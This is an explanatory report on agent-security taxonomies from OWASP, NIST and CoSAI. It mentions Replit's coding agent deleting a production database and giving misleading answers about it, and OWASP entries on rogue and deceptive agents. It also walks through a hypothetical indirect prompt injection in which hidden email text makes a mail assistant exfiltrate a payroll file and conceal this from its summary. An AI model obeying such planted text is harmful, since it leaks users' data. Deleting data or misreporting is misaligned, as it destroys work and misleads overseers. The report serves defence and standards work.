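# Shared taxonomies of threats to AI agents from OWASP, NIST and CoSAI, and the missing exchange of attack techniques

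## AI agents, the attacks on them, and three kinds of shared reference

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools such as email, a web browser or code execution. Companies use agents to answer mail, edit files and write software, often with nobody checking each step, and attackers have learned to steer agents by planting text where the agents will read it. Several bodies now publish lists of the ways agents fail or come under attack. The main ones are OWASP, an open community of security practitioners; NIST, the US standards agency; and CoSAI, an industry coalition. Their lists give defenders shared names for attacks, but a common complaint is that defenders mostly don't share the attacks themselves or the lessons from them.

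### The parts of an agent

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as one or more generative models plus scaffolding, meaning the ordinary software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. The model itself only turns text into more text. When an agent "sends an email", the model writes a request in a fixed format, the scaffolding runs the mail tool, and the result goes back to the model as text. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open protocol. The scaffolding also supplies the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any memory the agent keeps from earlier sessions. The tools run with a set of permissions, often the user's own, in which case the assistant can open any file its user can open.

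All of this reaches the model as a single run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the resulting weakness to SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database engine cannot treat the visitor's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates an instruction from a document that contains one. Developers can tag outside text as data, or train the model to give their own instructions priority. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it very possible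 that nobody will ever prevent them completely.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task instead of, or as well as, its user's. The distinction is useful because an agent can read injected text and still carry on with its job, though CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, treats the two terms as synonyms.

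Some failures need no attacker at all. NIST's request also covers models that nobody has tampered with but that pursue the wrong objective.

### A hijacked mail assistant

In a hypothetical case, Priya works in the finance office of a small manufacturer. Her AI assistant can search her mailbox, open files on the company drive and send email in her name.

1. A stranger sends Priya an email about delivery times. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, is one more paragraph. It tells any assistant processing the mailbox to find the current payroll file, forward it to an outside address and leave this out of its summary.
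2. The mail filter finds no link and no attachment, and lets the message through. Priya sees nothing that needs a reply.
3. Next morning she asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. The scaffolding fetches fourteen messages and places their text after her request. The white lettering has lost its colour on the way and now looks like every other line.
4. Instead of a summary, the model produces a request to search the drive for the payroll file. The scaffolding checks whether Priya's account may open it, and it may.
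5. The model produces a second request, for an email with the file attached. Priya's account may send mail too, so the file leaves the company.
6. Priya gets a tidy summary of fourteen messages.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on OWASP's agent work, describes a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot that works in much the same way.

The permission checks worked as designed, but they tested what Priya may do, and the request came from a stranger. Security people call a privileged program that an outsider misuses like this a confused deputy, and David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He passes on a design rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that rule, the assistant would have had no access to the drive while it handled the stranger's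 email. It also couldn't have done a fair part of what Priya wants from it, such as answering a supplier's question from a file.

### A taxonomy, a standard and an exchange

People often confuse three kinds of shared reference. One is a threat taxonomy, an ordered set of named categories for the ways a system can be attacked or can fail. Priya's security officer could file the case under OWASP's "Agent Goal Hijack", look up the entry's mitigations, and check the company's other agents for the same exposure. (The names still shift a little, and the entry also appears as "Agent Behavior Hijack" in Sotiropoulos's slides.) But the category does not contain the white paragraph, the outside address or the name of the product, so nobody could use it to find a second copy of the email.

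A standard is a specification agreed through a formal process that products or practices can be checked against. The European standards body ETSI has one for AI security in general, TS 104 223, and David C ties his advice to it. With a suitable standard for agents, the manufacturer could have demanded proof before buying that the assistant sends no file outside without a person's approval, and an auditor could have tested the claim. That might well have prevented the loss. But no one would have learned from the standard about the email circulating that week, and a better-worded message can still defeat a product that conforms.

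NIST presented the draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), its taxonomy of attacks on AI, as a common language meant to inform other standards. Although a standards agency published it, the taxonomy is not itself a standard, because it defines terms that companies can use but sets no requirements for them to meet.

In an exchange, organisations share details of actual attacks, incidents and fixes. Here the manufacturer would pass on the email, the sequence of tool requests and, later, the vendor's remedy. Another customer could search its mailboxes for the paragraph the same afternoon, and a rival vendor could try it on its own assistant. The organisations would be sharing the attack technique, which is a specific, repeatable way of carrying out an attack. However, an exchange doesn't require anyone to fix anything, and without common names the recipients will struggle to match one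 report with another. It can also give attackers information they can use. NIST asked in its request which kinds of disclosure could create new vulnerabilities, and how to keep such information secure between the parties.

The size of the problem is also hard to judge because organizations share so little about attacks. In August 2026 OWASP ranked prompt injection first among threats to language-model applications despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* (2026). The low number could mean that there were few attacks, or that companies in the manufacturer's position told nobody about them or, like Priya, never noticed them.

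### How ordinary software security does it

Before 1999, every vulnerability database and scanning tool had its own names for flaws, and matching one tool's output to another's took a lot of work, according to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed flaw one number.

Typically a researcher finds a flaw in a product and tells the supplier privately, and both agree to keep quiet while the supplier writes a fix. Many suppliers are CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations that the programme authorises to assign numbers, and these suppliers reserve a number for the flaw. On the agreed day, the supplier publishes an advisory and a CVE record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the record must identify at least one affected product, state the type of vulnerability,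 describe it in prose and link to a public reference. If a flaw is already public and the supplier refuses to assign a number, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the programme can direct another authority to assign one. Scanners, patching tools and national response teams then use the same number for the flaw. The programme had 408 numbering authorities in 40 countries by September 2024, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 new entries for 2025.

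CVE is a register of particular vulnerabilities, each identified by a number. The number does not rank a vulnerability by urgency, as speakers said at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), and a CVE record does not have to include the attack. A separate taxonomy, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), covers kinds of vulnerability. The non-profit MITRE maintains CWE, which listed 956 weaknesses in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

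Threat information also spreads through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). HSToday traces ISACs to a 1998 US presidential directive, which told federal agencies to encourage industries to set up bodies for sharing threat information. Each ISAC collects and analyses threat information for one sector and sends warnings to its members. The National Council of ISACs now links 28 organisations, whose operations centres share information in daily and weekly calls, according to its *About NCI*. Because warnings go to members, one bank's warning can reach other banks quickly, but whether it reaches the company that made the faulty software depends on other channels.

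### Why agent failures fit badly

The CVE rules do not exclude agents. A numbering authority must not reject a flaw merely because the technology is AI, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a number. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, listed 32 CVE records under the CWE entry for prompt injection in early December 2026. That count is rough, because one of the records concerns a library call in an IBM operating system and, going by its description, involves no language model. Priya's case may not belong under that entry either, since indirect prompt injection may need a different one, according to the notes to the entry, MITRE's *CWE-1427*.

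One difficulty is that attacks on agents are hard to repeat reliably. With most software flaws, the same input to the same version does the same damage. The white paragraph might leak the file on Monday and yield a harmless summary on Tuesday, so a vendor who tries it once may be unable to reproduce a valid report. MITRE advises running each test several times, and again whenever the model or its weights change. A November 2026 CVE record for Amazon's hosted development tool Kiro Web shows that the format is also awkward for flaws that depend on the model. The flaw arose only when agents ran certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The field for affected products lists only versions of Kiro Web, and the models appear in the prose description, so software that reads only the field would miss them.

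Numbering authorities should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists, but the number is most useful to someone who can install a corrected version. If David C is right, the weakness underlying every agent has no fix, only measures that make attacks less likely and less damaging. A filter for the exact wording of the white paragraph would stop that email but none of its paraphrases. Many agents also run on the supplier's servers, where customers install nothing. OpenAI (2025) generally does not reserve CVE numbers for server-side issues, and its policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own rules) and other model behaviour. Amazon did assign a number to the Kiro Web flaw, although it had dealt with the problem itself and customers did not need to do anything. Whether an attack on a hosted agent leaves a public record therefore depends partly on the supplier. *Abuse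 Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no disclosure channel for reporting such problems.

The last difficulty is that products generally share a CVE number only if they share the vulnerable code. If the white paragraph worked on five assistants from five suppliers with no code in common, it would normally get five numbers, with nothing in them to link them to the same email. (A related rule calls for a single number when there is no secure way to use another product's functionality. Applying it to agents built on one model would require someone to rule that the model can't be used securely, which is disputed.) *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that universal vulnerabilities in AI often affect several models or providers at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would route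 flaw reports by tag, so that Meta, for instance, could subscribe to everything marked "Llama 3.3".

### OWASP, NIST and CoSAI

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation. Its agent project has hundreds of contributors and a review board that includes members from NIST, Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, describes its output as practical guidelines, and no company has to follow them.

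NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Department of Commerce. It consults widely, and Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted over 80 substantive comments on its request about agents. Its legal functions include compiling data and helping industry improve its products, but they do not include policing those products. Its guidance therefore binds a company only where a contract, a regulator or another agency requires it.

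The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a group of technology companies. Matt Sanner, a security leader at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, holds an elected seat on its board. CoSAI has no public authority, so its members and their customers decide how much weight to give its guidance.

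## The OWASP threat list and Top 10 for agentic applications

OWASP covers threats to agents in two documents. The longer one, *Agentic AI* (2025), first came out in February 2025 and describes individual threats, with attack scenarios and countermeasures. The shorter one, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, sorts much of the same material into ten categories. OWASP (2025) published it on 9 December 2025 as a starting point for people who build or defend agents. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, announced a minor update to the longer document to align it with the Top 10.

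### Seventeen threats

The updated document numbers its threats from T1 to T17. The earlier version had 15, according to a summary from Tech Jacks Solutions, so T16 (abuse of protocols such as MCP) and T17 (compromised components) are probably new. OWASP did not fully update the text, because a passage five pages before the entry for T17 still explains why OWASP did not add a supply-chain threat.

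A typical entry is T1, memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory. In one scenario, the attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel agent's assistant until the assistant stores it and starts booking chartered flights as free. OWASP advises developers to check content before an agent stores it, keep sessions separate, and take snapshots of memory so they can roll it back. OWASP also distinguishes T1 from data poisoning, which appears in its older list for language-model applications. Data poisoning corrupts static data, such as training data, while memory poisoning changes what an agent remembers as it runs.

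A developer finds the threats that apply to a particular agent by answering six questions: whether it works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people to do its job, and works with other agents. Each yes leads to a group of threats. For Priya's mail assistant, the question about tools alone brings in six of the seventeen threats. The assistant works alone, so she can drop the three about systems of several agents. OWASP chose not to base the list on an established threat-modelling method such as STRIDE, reasoning that such methods can put newcomers off. The list also leaves out threats that any web application faces, so it is not enough as a developer's only checklist.

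### The ten categories

Most of the examples below come from Sotiropoulos's slides. The last column lists the detailed threats with the closest definitions, matched by wording, so OWASP's own cross-references may differ.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Closest threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | A hidden line in an email turns "summarise this thread" into "send the thread and its attachments out" | T6 goal manipulation |
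| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent does harm with a legitimate tool, inside its permissions | A crafted input makes valid records look old, and the agent deletes them while "cleaning up" | T2 tool misuse |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | A minor agent picks up a coding assistant's GitHub token and, at an attacker's request, makes a private repository public | T3 privilege compromise, T9 identity spoofing |
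| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, model or prompt from outside changes the agent's behaviour | A GitHub tool returns text with suggested next steps, and the agent carries them out | T17 supply chain compromise |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | Auto-GPT reads a web page that tells it to download a script, runs the script, and gives the attacker control of the host computer | T11 code attacks |
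| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted information steers the agent's later work | Text in Gemini's long-term memory leads to wrong answers weeks afterwards | T1 memory poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A fake agent with a copied description receives privileged instructions from the others | T12 communication poisoning, T16 protocol abuse |
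| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A monitoring agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down the network | T5 cascading hallucinations |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve something harmful because the agent sounds sure | An assistant reports that a payment passed its policy checks, and a finance worker approves a fraud | T15 human manipulation, T10 overwhelmed reviewers |
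| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and works against its owner | Replit's coding agent deleted a production database and gave misleading answers about it | T13 rogue agents, T7 deceptive behaviour |

Only some of these pairs match closely. ASI08 is broader than T5 because it covers cascades set off by any fault, while T5 covers only false information that a model makes up or repeats. ASI09 is about people who trust an agent too much, and T10 is about reviewers who get so many requests that they stop reading them, so the two need different remedies.

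Three threats have no obvious category among the ten. T4, resource overload, more closely matches "unbounded consumption" in OWASP's list for language-model applications. T14, in which people exploit the trust between agents, could go under ASI03 or ASI07. T8, the lack of usable logs, may have no category of its own because it is more a condition that hides attacks than an attack, but it matters a good deal to anyone investigating an incident.

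### One attack under several headings

The attack on Priya's assistant fits at least three entries in the longer list. The white paragraph replaced the agent's plan with the attacker's, which is T6. The agent then searched the drive and sent mail within its permissions, which is T2. An outsider also caused an email to be sent in Priya's name, which is close to a scenario under T9. OWASP mentions agent hijacking under both T2 and T6.

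The lists also classify some incidents inconsistently. The longer document uses the tampering with Amazon's Q coding assistant as an example of a supply chain attack, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it to illustrate tool misuse. The Replit deletion likewise appears under supply chain in one and under rogue agents in the other. A few definitions are inconsistent too. In the summary table, T7 (misaligned and deceptive behaviour) arises "without direct malicious input", but in the fuller description it occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or the agent's own tendency to get round constraints. Filing a case under T7 therefore doesn't establish whether an attacker was involved.

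OWASP's scoring project has its own list of agent risks. OWASP says it repeats material across the entries on purpose, because real cases share causes and the risks reinforce one another.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes how a goal hijack can lead to tool misuse, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the result. On that reading, the categories are steps in an attack, and Priya's case is a goal hijack followed by tool misuse.

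This answer is useful to a designer, who wants to know every point at which to block an attack. It makes incident counts unreliable, though, because two careful analysts could correctly sort the same hundred incidents and get different totals for each category.

### Votes, incidents and rank

The Agentic Top 10 rests mainly on expert judgement, informed by incidents. OWASP's press release (2025) reports over 100 contributors and more than a year of work, and also names the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute among the bodies represented on the review board. Sotiropoulos also mentions a public consultation that included the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, its financial regulator, JPMorgan and Airbus. Many contributors work for companies that sell agents or products to protect them, and some endorsements in the press release double as advertisements. Both are normal for OWASP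 and don't make the list wrong, but these companies gain when buyers worry about the risks on it.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a named incident or demonstrated exploit for six of the ten categories. The slides' examples for the other four (identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced trust) seem hypothetical. These four risks may still be serious. They may lack named incidents because systems of many cooperating agents are fairly new, and because fraud that exploits misplaced trust can look like ordinary human error.

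OWASP tried to check expert judgement against incident records in the new edition of its separate Top 10 for LLM Applications, released on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). That list covers software built on language models, whether or not it acts as an agent. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that it gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. According to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026), the incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and practitioners' judgement for three quarters.

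Excessive agency, where an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling, where other software accepts a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, and it was among the leading risks by number of incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information stayed first and second.

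Michael Bargury, who co-leads OWASP's scoring project and is chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, said in the OWASP (2026) announcement that experts' views matched the incidents most clearly on excessive agency. They matched much less on prompt injection. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) says in its headline that the top risk "almost didn't make it", so the vote seems to have kept it there.

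The practitioners had some reason to overrule the count, since many attacks on agents are never publicly recorded. But their vote doesn't show how common such attacks are either, because it measures what practitioners worry about, and they rely on the same incomplete record as everyone else.

Even a complete count would not include the number of agents at risk, so nobody could turn it into a rate, and it would give a leaked password the same weight as a leaked customer database. Excessive agency's third place in the ranking is a sensible reason to review an agent's permissions early, but it does not show how likely or how damaging the failure is.

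### A score for a single flaw

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, rates a particular flaw in a particular agent. It starts from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The idea of OWASP is that the same flaw does more damage in a system that can act on its own, so AIVSS adds an uplift:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

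AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the scores for ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The features are its autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, dealings with other agents, and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

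Suppose an assessor gives the flaw in Priya's assistant a CVSS score of 6.0. The assistant scores one point each for acting without approval, taking instructions in plain language and behaving unpredictably. It scores half a point each for its tools, use of context, incomplete logs and short-term memory, and nothing for the other three features, so the factor sum is 5. Since someone has already used the attack, the uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the score with weak defences is 8.0, which is "High". Partial defences lower it to 6.6, which is "Medium", and strong ones to 5.4.

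That last figure is lower than the CVSS score the assessor started from. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum, including that score. A flaw behind strong defences can therefore never score above 6.7 or reach the "High" band, however bad it is. This makes the final score depend heavily on how the assessor judges the defences. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak defences unless they can show otherwise, and calls the 0.67 factor for strong defences provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work.

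The weights are also a matter of convention. OWASP identifies autonomy, tools and natural language as the features that matter most for tool misuse, yet the formula counts all ten features equally. OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as the same. Comparing the two parts of the sum may be more useful than the total. If a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 ends up at 7.1, the danger comes mostly from what the agent is free to do, and OWASP advises restricting the agent before working on the flaw.

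AIVSS lists ten core risks of its own, in descending order of severity as experts judged it, and maps them to the Agentic Top 10 in an appendix. The ninth, untraceability, has no category in the Top 10. The tenth is the manipulation of an agent's goals, which the Agentic Top 10 lists first, as goal hijack. The two lists may be ordered by different criteria, but a company that set its budget by a category's position would spend quite differently depending on which OWASP document it used.

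### Guides, controls and formal standards

OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, from November 2026, is a technical guide to building secure agents for developers, security architects and defenders. It covers agent design, identity and access, runtime protection, the supply chain and testing, for both single agents and groups of agents.

In September 2026 OWASP also announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP presents this as a step from guidance towards runtime enforcement, with controls that apply while an agent is working. The announcement does not describe a formal process of agreement or a way to check conformity, so for now it is safer to treat the document as a specification that companies may adopt than as an established standard.

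OWASP has a route into formal standards, mostly through another project, the *AI Exchange*. This free, 384-page guide covers AI security in general, from attacks through a model's inputs to attacks on the systems where developers train it. OWASP credits the guide with shaping ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act, and describes a partnership with the formal standards process. Individuals also bring material into standards. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's code of practice on AI security, which is now part of ETSI's baseline requirements.

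Volunteers' guidance can therefore end up in documents that buyers and auditors rely on. But the Exchange covers far more than agents, and its influence on ISO/IEC 27090 does not make the ten agent categories requirements.

### What a defender would recognise

The ten categories contain nothing a security officer could search the mailboxes for, and the longer document is only somewhat more useful. It describes a scenario called "indirect plan injection", in which a tool's output contains hidden instructions and the agent treats them as part of its task. This is nearly Priya's case, but the one-sentence description includes no wording, product or sequence of tool requests.

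The project's incident tracker, a public table on the code-sharing site GitHub, is more concrete. The entry for an attack called AgentSmith, from June 2025, has a one-line description, a category code and a link to the security company that reported it, so how much a defender can learn depends on the linked page. Coverage depends on what volunteers submit. For example, *ASI Tracker* (ppcvote, 2026) proposed adding three incidents involving agents that handle cryptocurrency because no existing entry covered such agents. Outsiders can add attacks that were publicly reported, but not those that victims kept quiet.

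OWASP also runs FinBot, a game in which players try out their security skills on an agent in a controlled environment, and publishes code for deliberately vulnerable agents. Watching an attack succeed on one of these agents teaches a developer more than a definition does, but it doesn't show which attacks are currently in circulation.

Wilson wants companies to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong or be tricked, and to limit what it can reach, so that a defender doesn't have to recognise the attack. According to Constantin, Wilson advises companies to prefer read-only tools, make requests under the user's own limited identity, put a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and have a person approve anything that is hard to undo. If Priya's assistant had needed her approval to send a file outside the company, the wording of the white paragraph would have mattered much less.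 Wilson is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, but his argument doesn't depend on any product.

It would still have mattered somewhat, because the paragraph could have told the assistant to describe the attachment as a delivery schedule, and Priya, who approves a dozen such requests a day, might well have clicked yes. OWASP covers this too, in ASI09 and T10. But a developer designing an approval screen that people don't approve without checking would want to know what attackers wrote and which requests busy people accepted, and that information is in records of real attempts, not in the ten categories.

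## The NIST taxonomy of attacks and its work on agent standards

OWASP sorts failures by what goes wrong in the agent, because its readers want to know where to block them. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, instead classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. It is named after the research field that studies attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. NIST published the latest final edition in March 2025. A draft successor from November 2026 concentrates on agents, and NIST is also doing separate work that is meant to lead to agent standards.

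### Five dimensions of an attack

In the 2025 edition, NIST describes an attack along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The NIST taxonomy groups attacks by the type of system and by the stage at which they occur, mainly during training or after deployment. Predictive AI assigns labels or numbers, as when a car's software recognises a stop sign. Generative AI, which includes agents built on language models, produces text, images or other content. During training, an attacker can tamper with the data or the model itself. After deployment the model is finished, so the attacker usually works through its input.

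An attacker may want to stop other people from using the system, which NIST calls an availability breakdown. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system do its job wrongly in a way that suits them. In a privacy compromise, the system leaks restricted information, either about the model or from data it can reach. Security people would normally call this a breach of "confidentiality", but NIST kept the word that researchers in the field use. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system, for example with a jailbreak.

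NIST lists four capabilities that someone attacking generative AI may have. Training data control lets an attacker insert or alter some of the examples a model learns from. Model control lets them change the model's parameters, for instance through a public fine-tuning service. Query access lets them send the model prompts, and resource control lets them change documents, web pages or other material that the model will read while it runs. NIST's diagrams connect each class of attack to the capabilities it needs, so a defender who can deny outsiders a capability can rule out the attacks that depend on it.

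An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from complete in white-box attacks to little or none in black-box attacks, where the attacker may only be able to send queries. Few real attackers have full knowledge. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

Each class of attack also has a number. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015 under availability, integrity and privacy, because the same technique can serve all three goals. But model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has three numbers: 011 under availability, 026 under integrity and 051 under supply chain attacks. Software that counted incidents by number would therefore give one total for indirect prompt injection, whatever the attacker's goal, but three separate totals for model poisoning.

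The taxonomy leaves out ordinary attacks on the computers that run an AI system, which NIST considers a matter for existing security taxonomies. It also leaves out failures that involve no attacker. For example, it doesn't cover the Replit agent's deletion of a production database, which OWASP lists under rogue agents, unless someone caused the deletion on purpose.

### The payroll theft in NIST's terms

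Priya's assistant runs on a language model, so the system is generative. The attack came after deployment, since the stranger never touched the model or its training data. If the stranger had instead planted text on web pages that the developer later collected for training, the model could have learned to obey a secret phrase. The theft might have looked the same to Priya, but NIST would class it as backdoor poisoning, and the developer would have had to prevent it months earlier.

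The stranger had two of the attacker goals that NIST defines. The payroll file left the company, which is a privacy compromise. Priya also asked for an honest summary of her mail and got one that hid an email sent in her name, which is an integrity violation. The attack didn't affect availability, since the assistant kept working for everyone. It also wasn't misuse enablement, because the stranger wasn't trying to get forbidden content out of the model.

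The stranger needed only one capability, resource control, which let them put text where the assistant would read it. They had no query access, because they never typed anything into the assistant. If Priya had written the malicious instruction, NIST would call it a direct prompting attack, which has a different number and needs different defences.

This dimension would probably help her security officer most. The company can limit query access by putting the assistant behind a login, but it can't take resource control away from strangers, because Priya's job requires her to receive email from them. The defence therefore has to limit what the assistant may do after it has read a message. On poisoned models, NIST similarly advises treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that output under an attacker's control does less damage.

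NIST's scale of attacker knowledge fits this attack less well. The attack is roughly black-box, since the stranger didn't need to know how the model was built, but they did need to make a fair guess that the assistant could search the company drive and send mail without asking. NIST defines the scale mainly by knowledge of training data, model architecture and settings, so it suits attacks on a model better than attacks on a model with tools.

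The security officer would assign NISTAML.015, which is filed under both privacy and integrity. NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources", also looks close. Two analysts would probably agree on NISTAML.015 more readily than on the three OWASP threats that fit the case, because they only have to establish how the text got in. But a web page that makes a chatbot praise a particular vacuum cleaner would get the same number. The number gives very little information about what the agent did next, which OWASP's entry for tool misuse covers, so a useful incident record would need both the NIST number and the OWASP entry.

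### The November 2026 draft

The 2025 edition gives agents little room. It mentions hijacking briefly, and the section headed "Security of Agents" takes up less than a page.

On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, with comments due by 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and how to mitigate them. The main addition it names is a separate index of attacks on agents, alongside the general one. People writing reports or contracts can use that index to refer to a particular attack on agents, instead of using a number designed for all generative AI.

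The draft keeps much of the framework, including the hierarchy of methods, stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, and its abstract repeats the 2025 one almost word for word. NIST's keywords for the draft still include "chatbot" but not "agent". The five authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the UK's AI Security Institute and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, and all worked on the 2025 edition. Anyone commenting before the deadline might check whether the new index can accommodate an agent's tools and permissions, since these determined how much the stranger could steal from Priya's company.

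The draft replaces the 2025 edition's "AI systems" with "SI systems" throughout, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". NIST's announcement gives no reason, but the wording almost certainly follows President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September. Other agencies made the same change. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to rename AI in its documents and digital systems because of the order. The order also explains why CAISI now appears as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

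The taxonomy covers the same kind of system despite the new term. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the government uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. It is an awkward choice for a document meant to provide a common language, because OWASP still writes "AI" and researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. Someone searching for guidance on "AI agents" could easily miss the newest federal document on the subject.

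### What CAISI asked

CAISI's request for information, published on 8 January 2026, covers more than the taxonomy does. NIST divides the risks into three classes: attacks on the model during training or while it runs, models with intentionally placed backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. The taxonomy has no category for the third class.

The request is also narrower in that it covers only agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent itself. Priya's assistant qualifies because it sends email, while a chatbot that only answers questions does not. The request also excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

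The questions fall into five groups:

1. which threats are peculiar to agents, and how they are changing;
2. which controls work, how mature they are, and what keeps companies from adopting existing guidance;
3. how to assess a particular agent, and what the model's developer should tell the companies that build on the model;
4. how to limit and monitor the places where agents act;
5. where research and government help are most urgent, and what would speed up the adoption of security practices.

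NIST asked how far developers can undo an agent's unwanted actions. In Priya's case they could not undo the action, because nobody can reliably recall an email from a stranger's mailbox. NIST also asked how patching an agent differs from patching other software, and how anyone could track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet. Tracking that volume would help turn OWASP's incident counts into rates.

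NIST named nine priority questions for people with little time. The list leaves out the questions about what model developers should disclose to others and what would speed up adoption. NIST may still have considered those questions important, but leaving them out probably reduced the number of answers it got to them.

The request was also a poor way to collect attacks. NIST asked for concrete examples and case studies, but said it would publish all relevant comments without redaction and that nobody should include confidential material. Priya's employer could have described the theft in general terms, but it would have been unwise to attach the email, the list of tool requests and the name of a product that was still vulnerable. NIST took up information sharing separately, at a workshop in May 2026.

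### Standards, identities and overlays

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, while the request was still open. The initiative supports industry-led standards and open protocols, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). NIST does not plan to write all the standards itself. Pillsbury expects work on security controls, identity, testing, and interoperability between agents from different suppliers. CAISI also announced listening sessions for April on what keeps banks, hospitals and schools from adopting AI.

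A second NIST body, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation, meaning how an agent proves which agent it is and how a company decides what that agent may do. Priya's assistant had no identity of its own, so the mail server received a request from Priya's account, and Priya is allowed to send the payroll file to the company's accountant. If the assistant had a separate identity, the company could let Priya send payroll files but forbid her assistant from doing so, and the logs would show which of them had sent the email.

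Even with its own account, the assistant would still have been a confused deputy if it had broad permissions. Authorisation, which means deciding which actions to allow for which task, is therefore harder than identity. According to Pillsbury, the project may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity standards apply to agents.

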